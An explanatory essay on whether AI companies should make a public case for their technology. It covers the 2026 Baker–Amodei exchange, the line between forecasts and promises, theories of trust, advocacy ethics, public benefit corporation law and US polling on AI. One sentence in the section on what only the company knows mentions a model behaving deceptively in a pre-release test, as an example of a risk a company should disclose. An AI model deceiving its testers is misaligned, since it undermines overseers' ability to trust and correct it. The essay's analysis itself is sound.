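# Whether AI companies should argue for their technology, and what overpromising does to public trust

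## The dispute and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence argue for it in public. Executives at firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said that AI will help cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and some of them also warn that it could put many people out of work or cause a catastrophe. A company makes a *positive case* when it argues that its technology does, or will do, more good than harm. Much of the public doubts that case. Americans now express this doubt in opinion polls and, in many places, by fighting the data centers that AI runs on. People in the industry disagree about who is to blame for this and what companies should say next.

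### The exchange of August 2026

In mid-August 2026 the technology investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for fueling the public's hostility to AI. Baker was speaking on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Baker said this hostility was making business harder and could cause the United States to lose its lead in the technology. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) summarized the warnings that critics had in mind, which were that AI could centralize power and displace workers on a large scale. Baker wanted Amodei to become "a more positive advocate for his own industry", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

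Baker had also repeated a rumor that Amodei expected Anthropic to one day be perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked someone on X for the correction, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

Amodei answered that post on X on 15 August in two parts, the first about regulation. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning that it stirs up fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, citing as an example California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The accusation bears on the rest of the exchange because someone who believes it will discount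 Amodei's warnings as self-serving, much as someone else discounts talk of cures as advertising.

The second part, whose central paragraph the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, was about messaging. Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and took this seriously, but doubted that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He described the problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", decades old, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of looking for new ways to "screw them over". He said a glitzy advertising campaign would not fix it, because the line that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people think deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he said. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises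 to benefit the world".

Baker and Amodei were arguing about three questions. The first is whether a company ought to make the positive case for its technology, which is a question about duty. The second is whether making that case changes anyone's mind, which is a question about audiences that evidence could settle. The third is what unkept promises do to the people who heard them, which Amodei raised when he conceded that promises had gone undelivered.

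Whether a company's case for AI is ethical is a separate question from whether it wins public support. A misleading campaign might win people over and still be wrong, and candor might be a duty even where it loses a company support. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei's closing line, in which he separates the two questions. He wrote that "Honesty is the right thing on the merits" and that for public credibility it is no worse than ignoring risks, and perhaps better. The first claim could be true even if the second were false.

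The second half has its critics. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that talk of safety makes people picture danger, and that airlines learned to keep the word out of their advertising for this reason. Even if Gioino is right about audiences, it doesn't follow that a company that believes its product is dangerous may keep quiet about it. Airlines kept giving passengers the safety briefing that the law requires, so their example is better evidence about what belongs in an advertisement than about what a company may withhold.

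The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* described Amodei's explanation for the distrust as broader and harder to test than the one he rejected. That seems fair, because a decades-old suspicion of corporations is compatible with almost any poll result.

### Claims, forecasts and promises

Amodei wrote of "promises", but much of what AI companies say about the future is not a promise, and the differences matter when someone wants to hold a company to what it said.

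A *benefit claim* is a statement that AI has produced, or now produces, a particular good. The journalist Kahn made a modest one when he wrote that, on a family vacation, the AI summaries in Google Search were often accurate and far more convenient than looking through several web pages. Because his claim is about something that has already happened, evidence for or against it can already exist when he makes it. Readers can ask how many of the summaries were right and how long an ordinary search would have taken, and they could ask the same of a company that made the claim in an advertisement.

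A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen that does not commit the speaker to making it happen. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Listeners cannot check such a claim when it is made, so they can only assess it by the forecaster's reasons and how earlier forecasts turned out. Fortune judged that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, but less accurate about their effects on the world. Forecasts can also be pessimistic. In the same essay, Amodei predicted that AI would displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

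A *promise* invites others to rely on the speaker to bring something about. Near the end of his August post, Amodei promised that once Anthropic had accomplished something real, the whole world would hear about it. Ma reported that Amodei also vowed to make no empty promises until then. He has the power to keep both promises. He made no such promise about the medical results themselves. According to The Next Web, he said only that Anthropic hopes to have "early glimmers" within months and the major results within years.

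It matters whether a company has made a forecast or a promise, because a company whose forecast fails was mistaken, while one that fails to keep a promise has let somebody down and owes them an explanation, possibly more.

A *safety commitment* is a company's public promise about how it will limit the risks of its models. In a company statement on American AI leadership, Amodei wrote, "There are products we will not build and risks we will not take". This is a promise in the full sense, since Anthropic decides what it builds. But the sentence doesn't name the products or the risks, which an outsider would need to know to detect a breach.

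*Hype* is exaggeration that leads an audience to expect more than the evidence supports. "AI will cure cancer" is a fair example when used as a bare slogan, because cancer is a large family of diseases and the slogan gives no date, type of cancer or reason to believe it. Claims about danger can also be hype, and Sacks's complaint against Anthropic amounts to accusing it of this.

Amodei has warned against hype about both the benefits and the risks of AI. Sherwood News reported that his 2024 essay on the benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, criticized others in the field for being too grandiose, sounding like propagandists and weighing the subject down with "sci-fi baggage". His later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. These warnings don't prove that he has avoided hype himself.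 A speaker can also create hype without lying, by choosing true statements that leave a false impression.

*Overpromising* means raising expectations above what the speaker can deliver, or has good reason to think it can deliver. In an older case that also concerns cancer, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in 2013 that they would use IBM's Watson system in a mission to end cancer, starting with leukemia. University auditors later found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project, and the tool never went into routine use with patients.

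A company overpromises when it promises something without good grounds, even if good luck later lets it deliver. Overpromising is easily confused with failing to deliver, which can happen through bad luck even when a company had excellent reasons for its promise. Amodei conceded that companies have not delivered "yet", which leaves open whether they overpromised. Settling that would require knowing what they had reason to believe when they spoke.

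### Why a forecast can sound like a promise

A prediction can sound like a promise when the speaker controls the outcome and knows more about it than the listener. Few people feel betrayed when a weather forecaster wrongly predicts sunshine, but a customer makes plans when a builder predicts that the roof will be on by Friday. Chief executives of AI companies are closer to the builder, because they decide what their companies train and spend money on, and they see results that outsiders don't. When they say that AI will cure diseases, it is natural to hear a promise to make that happen.

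At the time of the August exchange, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion. The Next Web judged that this price rested almost entirely on what the technology will do rather than on what it has done. People who live near data centers also have a stake, through higher electricity bills or the loss of open land. If a company asks them to accept these burdens now while talking about later benefits, they can reasonably take those benefits as the company's side of a bargain.

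Statements also lose their qualifications as they are repeated. In January, Fortune reported that Amodei's jobs forecast applied to half of *entry-level* knowledge workers within five years. By August, Ma's article in the same magazine said he had predicted that AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs, without mentioning entry level or a date. If one magazine dropped these details within seven months, the general public is unlikely to hear the "could" in a long essay.

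And Amodei himself called them "our big promises". Having done so, he would find it awkward to say later that they were only predictions.

That defense may never have been complete. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a person can owe something to those who rely on them without having promised anything. Someone who carelessly leads others to expect them to act in a certain way, knowing that those people could lose by relying on it, should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. On this view, a company whose forecasts lead people to count on its actions has a duty of care toward them, though a weaker one than a promise would create. But if the public treated every forecast as a promise, executives would have good reason to stop forecasting, and people would lose warnings about jobs as well as talk of cures.

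### Trust and trustworthiness

Calling the public mood a "crisis of trust" suggests that the problem is a lack of trust. In TechRadar's opinion piece *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins argues instead that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted". If Collins is right, the public's distrust is not a mistake that better messaging could correct.

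This disagreement needs a distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which the British philosopher Onora O'Neill drew notably in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and in later work. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on someone without being able to check everything they do. *Trustworthiness* is being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone believes it. O'Neill thinks "more trust" is a poor goal. The clients of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, trusted him, and many were ruined as a result. People need to trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. She also points out that an institution cannot rebuild trust on its own, because other people decide whether to give it. The institution can, however, be trustworthy and give people evidence that helps them judge whether it is.

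The phrase "in the matter at hand" is important because trust can vary from one matter to another. A programmer may sensibly trust Anthropic's model to write code while doubting what the company says about employment. A single poll figure for "trust in AI" combines such judgments and cannot show whether the distrust is deserved.

The standard model of how people decide whether to trust someone comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party, and traces it to three perceptions of that party. *Ability* is skill in the particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is holding to principles that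 person finds acceptable, and keeping one's word is a large part of it. In the model, people also differ in how ready they are to trust anybody, and how things turn out after someone takes the risk changes how they see the other party next time.

In this model's terms, Amodei is diagnosing a lack of trust in companies' benevolence, since people who suspect a company of looking for ways to screw them over are not doubting its competence. But his remedy, curing cancer, would mainly prove ability. It would be a sign of benevolence only if the cure reached people on decent terms, and an OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that drug companies deliver advances constantly and people still distrust them. Amodei addresses motive most directly when he claims to support regulation that hurts the business interests of leading companies like his own. Unkept promises damage a company's reputation for ability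 if it tried and failed, and its reputation for integrity if it never had grounds for the promise, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell which happened.

AI companies want trust partly because their corporate customers cannot inspect the models they buy, and Gioino credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with reassuring those customers. Building data centers also depends on trust. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cited a Data Center Watch analysis which found that between January and March 2026 local opponents had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects with a combined value of $130 billion. Opposition groups had doubled in number to 833, across 49 states.

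A trusted company gets these advantages whether or not it deserves the trust, so its interest differs from the public's. Platformer found that some local complaints, such as those about water use, were often overstated, and that others, such as those about rising electricity bills, were legitimate. A company that wins a town's trust gets its data center whether or not it told residents the truth about their bills, but the residents benefit only if it did.

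## Deciding whether a company owes the public a positive case

Residents deciding whether to accept a data center need the truth about how it will affect their electricity bills. It is less obvious that they need the developer to tell them how much good AI will do. People who say that AI companies should "make the case" for their technology often don't distinguish between the two.

### Three duties

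A duty to *advocate* would require a company to try to persuade the public that its technology does more good than harm. A duty to *disclose* would require it to tell people any facts it knows, good or bad, that bear on their decisions. A duty *not to mislead* applies only once a company chooses to speak. It forbids the company from leaving its audience with a false belief, even through true statements.

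A company can disclose without advocating, and the reverse is also possible. It could publish every test result without comment, or it could run accurate advertisements for a cancer-screening tool while withholding evidence that another of its products is dangerous.

Companies have a duty not to mislead anyone who might act on their statements. What they must disclose depends more on the audience. Users rely on a model, so they need to know where it fails. Shareholders need to know what could ruin the business, and members of the public need to know about dangers that could affect them even if they never use the product. It is harder to say whether companies owe anyone advocacy, because a company doesn't normally wrong people by failing to praise what it sells. If companies do owe the public a positive case, the reason must be something special about AI.

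Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has come close to saying that AI companies have a duty to make a positive case to the public. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026), published in April, quotes him as saying it was "our job" to explain why AI will be "really good" for people, their families and society. A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Lehane called some of the public conversation about AI irresponsible and said such talk has consequences.

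The violence is a reason for people to be careful with frightening claims, but not yet a reason to promote anything, since a company could be careful by saying nothing. Lehane also criticized the optimists, mocking the idea that everyone will soon live in a beachside home and paint watercolors. But "really good for them, for their families" is itself a forecast about every listener, including those whose jobs AI may take. Angelo cited a survey of 6,000 executives, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which the vast majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations. That counts against predictions of imminent mass unemployment, but it doesn't support predictions of large gains for families either.

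Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, complained in November 2026 that "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits". He said the industry talks about the negatives and leaves out the positives. TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits’* argued in response that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini, and can appreciate the benefits while remaining unhappy. Schmidt's complaint is about skill, and a company can be bad at marketing without wronging anybody. His complaint also assumes people don't know the benefits, which seems doubtful for a chatbot they use every week and more plausible for a model only laboratories use.

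### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, supplied the most forceful argument for speaking up. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He was arguing against slowing AI down. To get from there to a company's duty to advocate takes several premises:

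1. AI will save people who would otherwise die.
2. Public fear delays that AI.
3. A company that argues for AI can shorten the delay.
4. Anyone who can save lives at little cost, without doing comparable harm, ought to do so.
5. Therefore AI companies ought to argue for AI.

The fourth premise resembles a principle the philosopher Peter Singer defended in 1972, and anyone who accepts it has to take small effects seriously. Suppose that a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, that fear would delay it by six months, and that a public campaign would shorten the delay by a tenth. The campaign would save about 500 people (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). If the real numbers were close to these invented ones, it would be hard to defend a company's decision to stay silent.

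Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. Someone who objects to a chatbot or a data center may not object to software that reads X-rays, so hostility to "AI" need not delay the AI that saves lives. A moratorium on all large models would be different, because medical researchers use general-purpose models too. The second question is more damaging. A campaign that makes people more willing to accept every kind of AI also speeds up any dangerous kinds, and counting the deaths they cause could shrink the 500 or make it negative.

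*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, gives another reason to doubt that fear is what holds cures back. It lists things that would limit even a superhumanly intelligent system: cells and animals grow at their own speed, human trials often take years, and good biological data are scarce. If a trial would take eight years however the public felt, reducing fear would not save any lives. But Amodei also wrote that regulation or "misplaced fears" had substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. So the strength of the argument depends on what is delaying a particular treatment.

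"Murder" would be the wrong word even if every premise held. A murderer intends a death, and a voter who opposes a data center because of the electricity bill does not. The argument depends on weighing harms against benefits, and the word makes that harder because nobody thinks a lower bill could justify a murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen went too far near the end of the manifesto, where he names "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of a campaign against technology.

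Andreessen also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology capture about 2% of the value it creates, leaving 98% to the rest of society. This estimate could support a better argument for advocacy than the one Andreessen made. A company that keeps $2 of every $100 has much less reason to argue for a technology than society has to want someone to argue for it, and some of the benefit of its arguing goes to its competitors. But the estimate is an average over many past innovations, so it can't tell us the value of a new one. The people who would receive the other $98 can also speak for themselves, as patients' groups often do when they campaign for new drugs.

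If a false fear is holding up a specific treatment that has done well in tests, a company that can correct the fear should do so, but it has no broader duty to argue for AI.

### What only the company knows

A company may learn things about its models months before anyone else does. This suggests a different argument:

1. An AI company knows things about the benefits of its technology that outsiders cannot find out.
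2. Patients, voters and legislators are making decisions for which they need to know them.
3. Someone who alone holds information that others need for important decisions ought to share it.
4. Therefore the company ought to tell the public about the benefits.

This is a better argument than the argument about lives, because it does not depend on whether anyone changes their mind. But it supports disclosing bad news as well as good, since the third premise does not distinguish between them. A company that uses it to justify talking about a promising drug must also talk about a worrying safety test. The argument also calls for information in a form that people can use. For example, a legislator deciding whether to fund AI for cancer screening would learn more from a trial report than from speeches.

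The first premise is also more often true of harms than of benefits. Customers usually notice when a product helps them, and the company has an incentive to publicize it. They are much less likely to learn that a model behaved deceptively in a test the company ran before release. Exclusive knowledge therefore gives a company at least as much reason to discuss risks as benefits.

### Shareholders and the public benefit corporation

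Directors have to look after their shareholders' interests. If public hostility lowers an AI company's value, as Gavin Baker's complaint implies, and a good public argument would reduce that hostility, then perhaps directors have to make the argument. But they would owe it to shareholders, not to skeptical voters. The duty to shareholders doesn't necessarily require a campaign, either. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, gives directors wide room to decide what serves the business, and a director could reasonably think a period of silence would serve it better. Duties to shareholders also don't excuse misleading the public. The law limits what a company may claim, and investors who buy shares because of exaggerated claims lose money when those claims prove false.

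Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and OpenAI's main business took the same form in 2025. Anthropic's stated purpose is, roughly, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter.

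The law does not require Anthropic's directors to campaign for AI, even if public support would help the company carry out its purpose. It tells directors to balance three interests but not what the result must be. A decision meets the requirement if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors could therefore consider all three interests and decide to say very little. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, so a member of the public who thinks the company has been too quiet about cures cannot. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

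The statute does impose a duty to disclose. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives and factual information about progress. The company does not have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it. A company that wanted to tell people about its benefits could start by publishing this statement.

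The balancing rule may matter most when a company is under pressure to exaggerate. Executives who are about to sell shares may feel they have to talk up the product. In a public benefit corporation, they cannot say the law forced them to, because it expressly requires them to consider the people a misleading campaign would hurt.

### Amodei's reasons for saying little

At the start of his 2024 essay, Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had not said much about the benefits of powerful AI. The first was leverage. He thought market forces would bring about AI and many of its benefits anyway, while people's actions could greatly change the likelihood of the risks, so work on the risks would achieve more.

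Amodei and Andreessen disagree about whether people can stop AI's benefits by slowing it down. Andreessen thinks they can, while Amodei thought the benefits were coming unless a disaster derailed everything. Amodei's view was easier to hold in 2024 than in 2026, when local opposition was holding up data centers across the United States. Even in 2024, he claimed it only for "many (not all)" of the benefits. Markets do little for people with rare diseases or no money, so a company's efforts might make more of a difference there. But paying for research would probably help those people more than talking about it.

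Amodei's second reason was that companies that talk about amazing benefits can come off as propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He added that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", which is financial slang for promoting what you already own. That worry would remain even if the audience trusted the company, because its executives could still talk themselves into believing their own advertising.

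He also wanted to avoid grandiosity. He disliked hearing AI executives talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. His last reason was that talk of uploaded minds and space colonies puts most people off, because it makes claims about AI seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

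Looking like a propagandist, sounding like a prophet and sounding like science fiction are problems with how the case is made, and a careful writer can avoid them. Only the points about leverage and the soul are reasons to limit the time spent on the subject, and both allow some. The four reasons therefore support saying little about the upside and saying it soberly, but they don't excuse a company for failing to tell people about a benefit they need to know about.

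Amodei wrote some fourteen thousand words about the upside anyway. People had mistaken him for a "doomer", he explained, when he thought that most of them underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be. His main reason, however, was that "we need hope as well". Fear motivates people but isn't enough, and there has to be some outcome in which everyone is better off for them to rally around. As an argument for a duty, it would go like this:

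1. Getting safely to a good future with AI will take cooperation between people who now quarrel.
2. They are more likely to cooperate if they can picture a future worth having.
3. The heads of AI companies are well placed to describe one.
4. Therefore they ought to describe it.

The second premise is plausible, though Amodei offered no evidence for it. The third is weak, and he partly conceded this. He had worked in biology and neuroscience but called himself an informed amateur in economic development. He thought a group of experts could write a much better version, for which his essay might be a "starting prompt". If so, a company could meet the need by helping such a group instead of writing the case itself. The essay also describes what might happen "if everything goes right", so it offers honest hope only to readers who remember that condition.

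He gave a similar explanation in August 2026. According to a Ukrainian report, *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), he said he wrote the essay because the AI industry was not painting an inspiring enough picture, and that his writing was about evenly balanced between risks and benefits. The claim of balance does not fit well with the essay itself, which says that he and Anthropic had not talked much about the upside and would probably keep talking a lot about risks. It makes more sense if he was counting only his long essays. The 2024 essay was hopeful, and its 38-page sequel of January 2026 warned, as summarized in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that governments, tech companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong.

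### What an interested party may say

Almost anything a company says in favor of its product may also make it money. The statement may still be true, but the company is likely to overrate its own evidence, and listeners have trouble telling conviction from salesmanship. A duty to advocate would make this worse, because a manager who believes that praising the product is morally required has one less reason to check whether it deserves the praise.

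Companies can also crowd out other voices by paying for advertising, hiring many of the experts and deciding who sees their data. In *The TARES Test*, the communication scholars S. Baker and Martinson (2001) wrote that persuaders should consider what happens to public debate if a few well-financed voices dominate it. They also quoted the opposite view from Scott Cutlip, a historian of public relations, who thought the profession serves democracy by giving every idea and institution a full and fair hearing. An AI company facing a hostile public might say it needs such a hearing, but Cutlip's argument would only permit it to speak, not oblige it to. AI executives also have little trouble getting heard. The Next Web and PYMNTS had both reported Amodei's August posts by the following day.

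So if companies may advocate, what may they say? Baker and Martinson proposed five principles, whose initials spell TARES:

- **Truthfulness** of the message. It must be accurate, and it must also not deceive by leaving things out.
- **Authenticity** of the persuader, who should believe in the product enough to recommend it to people they love.
- **Respect** for the audience, who should be able to make a free and rational choice, and whose interests come before the persuader's narrow self-interest.
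- **Equity** of the appeal. Either both sides have comparable information and understanding, or the persuader makes up for the gap.
- **Social responsibility**, which covers the effects on everyone else, including the effect on public debate.

Their example of a truthful-sounding deception is Profile bread, whose advertisements implied that eating it could help people lose weight because it had fewer calories than other breads. It had the same number of calories per ounce, but its slices were thinner. An AI company could mislead the public in the same way by announcing that its model had "helped to discover" a drug when the model had only summarized the literature for the chemists who discovered it.

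Equity is the hardest of the five for an AI company to satisfy. A shopper can weigh a slice of bread, but hardly anyone outside the company can judge a claim that an unreleased model will make drug discovery ten times faster. Under this principle, the company should either give people what they need to assess the claim or make a smaller one. Respect is also very demanding if taken literally, since it seems to forbid advertising any product when a competitor's would suit the customer slightly better. The authors describe all five as *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one binds unless another outweighs it in the circumstances.

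TARES mostly restricts people who have already decided to persuade. Its closest thing to a duty to advocate is a remark that responsible persuaders will "consider" giving time and talent to causes that clearly contribute to the common good, but a company could consider this and decline.

Edgett (2002), in *Toward an Ethical Framework for Advocacy in Public Relations*, found limits to the comparison between public relations advocates and lawyers. An executive might use that comparison to defend a one-sided case for AI, since critics will put the other side. But a court has rules, a judge and a trained opponent. In public debate, nobody has the authority to set the rules, the audience may not realize that an argument is lopsided, and an organization often has far more resources than its critics. Edgett therefore wanted advocates to assess a cause with detachment before taking it on. At an AI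 company, this would mean that someone with no stake in the campaign looks at the evidence first, which a chief executive who owns a large part of the company is badly placed to do.

Fitzpatrick and Gauthier argue in *Toward a Professional Responsibility Theory of Public Relations Ethics* that public relations professionals have obligations both to the organizations they serve and to the public interest. On this view, a company's spokespeople may take its side, but doing their job doesn't excuse misleading people. In *Ethics problems and theories in public relations*, Grunig (2014) calls unquestioned loyalty to an employer an "easy ethical escape route" because it turns every ethical problem into the boss's problem. All of these theories leave a lot to the conscience of people the company pays. Baker and Martinson borrow one remedy from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who asked whether a speaker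 would be willing to defend a choice before an audience of representative people. They treat this as a thought experiment, but a company could run the test by showing a draft claim and its evidence to a few dozen outsiders before publishing.

### A medical benefit and a possible harm

Suppose a company has built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the company's randomized trial, 2,000 of 10,000 patients died without the model and 1,700 of 10,000 died with it. The company also has nine reports from nurses that the model missed sepsis in patients taking steroids, which can hide a fever. Nobody has checked whether the model misses sepsis more often in these patients than in others, so the nine cases may not reflect a problem specific to steroids. The company has published none of this.

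In a six-step guide for the Public Relations Society of America, Fitzpatrick tells practitioners to identify everyone a decision will affect and define their obligation to each before choosing principles. In this case, those affected include the hospitals that use the model, their patients, shareholders and the wider public.

If the company's only duty were not to mislead, it could say nothing about the model. But once it announces that the model prevented 300 deaths, it has to say that it ran the trial itself, and it cannot call the model safe for every patient. To decide whether it may leave out the nine reports, it can use Baker and Martinson's checklist, which asks whether people would feel deceived if they later learned the whole truth. A doctor who relied on the announcement and then lost a patient on steroids would surely feel deceived.

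A duty to disclose would require the company to report both findings. It should immediately tell hospitals that already use the model about the nine reports, and say plainly how weak the evidence is, because they can check patients on steroids by hand in the meantime. The company should also publish the trial in enough detail for outsiders to examine it. It can still protect patients' records, which Edgett would allow, though she would not let a promise of confidentiality cover something that could harm other people. Shareholders also need to know about both findings, since the nine reports could affect sales as much as the trial does.

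The company might worry that the reports will scare hospitals into switching off a model that saves lives. That is a reason to explain the reports carefully. If patients on steroids took part in the trial, the company can point out that the 1,700 deaths already include any among those patients, and that there were still 300 fewer deaths with the model. Hospitals that know about the reports can keep benefiting from the model while watching the patients who may be at risk.

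A duty to advocate would go further and require the company to persuade hospitals to adopt the model. The argument from lives is strongest here, because the benefit is specific and each month of delay would lead to about 25 more deaths at hospitals that treat 10,000 such patients a year. Even so, the company may not have to do the persuading. Once it has published the trial, medical associations can recommend the model, and doctors have less reason to suspect the associations' motives. If no one else makes the case, and hospitals are rejecting the model because of a false rumor that the company can disprove, the company should speak up, and it should also mention the patients on steroids. It would still have no duty to tell the public that AI as a whole will be good for them, because a sepsis trial is not evidence of that.

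## Finding out why the public distrusts AI companies

Baker and Amodei explained the public's hostility differently. If executives' warnings turned people against AI, as Baker said, companies should warn less or choose their words better. If the hostility comes from an old suspicion of companies and from promises they haven't kept, as Amodei said, more speeches won't help much. Polls are better at showing what people think than why, but they also show when opinion changed, and any explanation has to fit that timing.

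### How opinion stands and when it moved

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, divided the concerned group by age:

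| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in Pew's wording can't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew gave a short definition and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it had already adopted the present wording by December 2022, when the figure was still 38%.

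Since 2023 the total has stayed within two points, about the size of the survey's margin of error. But over that period people under 30 have become much more worried, while people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried.

Gallup shows a different trend from Pew. Its May 2026 survey with Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) described this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes, though Pew's figure barely moved during those two years. The two surveys ask different questions, and someone could be just as worried as the year before and still decide that the harm now outweighs the good. Anyone who says that opinion turned against AI in 2026 is relying on Gallup's question and would reach a different conclusion from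 Pew's.

The answers a poll offers also affect how much hostility it finds. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of random samples of Americans. When Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one. It would be misleading to conclude from this that only 9% of Americans like AI, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an October survey of 2,545 adults by the polling company Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

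Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% said so.

Many people also want AI to slow down. Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Pew had found 63% in February, with only 2% saying "too slowly". In September, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The 38% is more telling, because it doesn't take much to be "somewhat" concerned about something that "could potentially" happen.

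Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry is high in Western countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's effect on society today mixed, but 35% called it negative and 10% positive. People in many of these countries hear about the same companies and use the same chatbots, so the companies' statements can't be the whole reason Americans dislike AI.

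### Trust in AI, in the companies and in their leaders

People can be concerned about AI because they believe the companies, so polls about concern don't measure trust. Someone who accepts Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs trusts his judgment about what AI can do, and has a good reason to worry. Commentators often treat these polls as measures of trust anyway. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, took Pew's 52% to mean that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it".

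Americans trust AI more than they used to, judging by what they rely on. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew worded the question slightly differently that year. One in five asks them for medical advice. Thirty percent of adults say chatbots help their productivity, and 5% say they hurt it.

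Trust in the companies has not risen with use. The same survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Among Republicans that share fell from 60% to 53%, while among Democrats it rose from 59% to 65%. Politics is a better explanation for these opposite shifts than the companies' conduct. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, while people in both parties could see the same products and hear the same promises. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI split even more along party lines.

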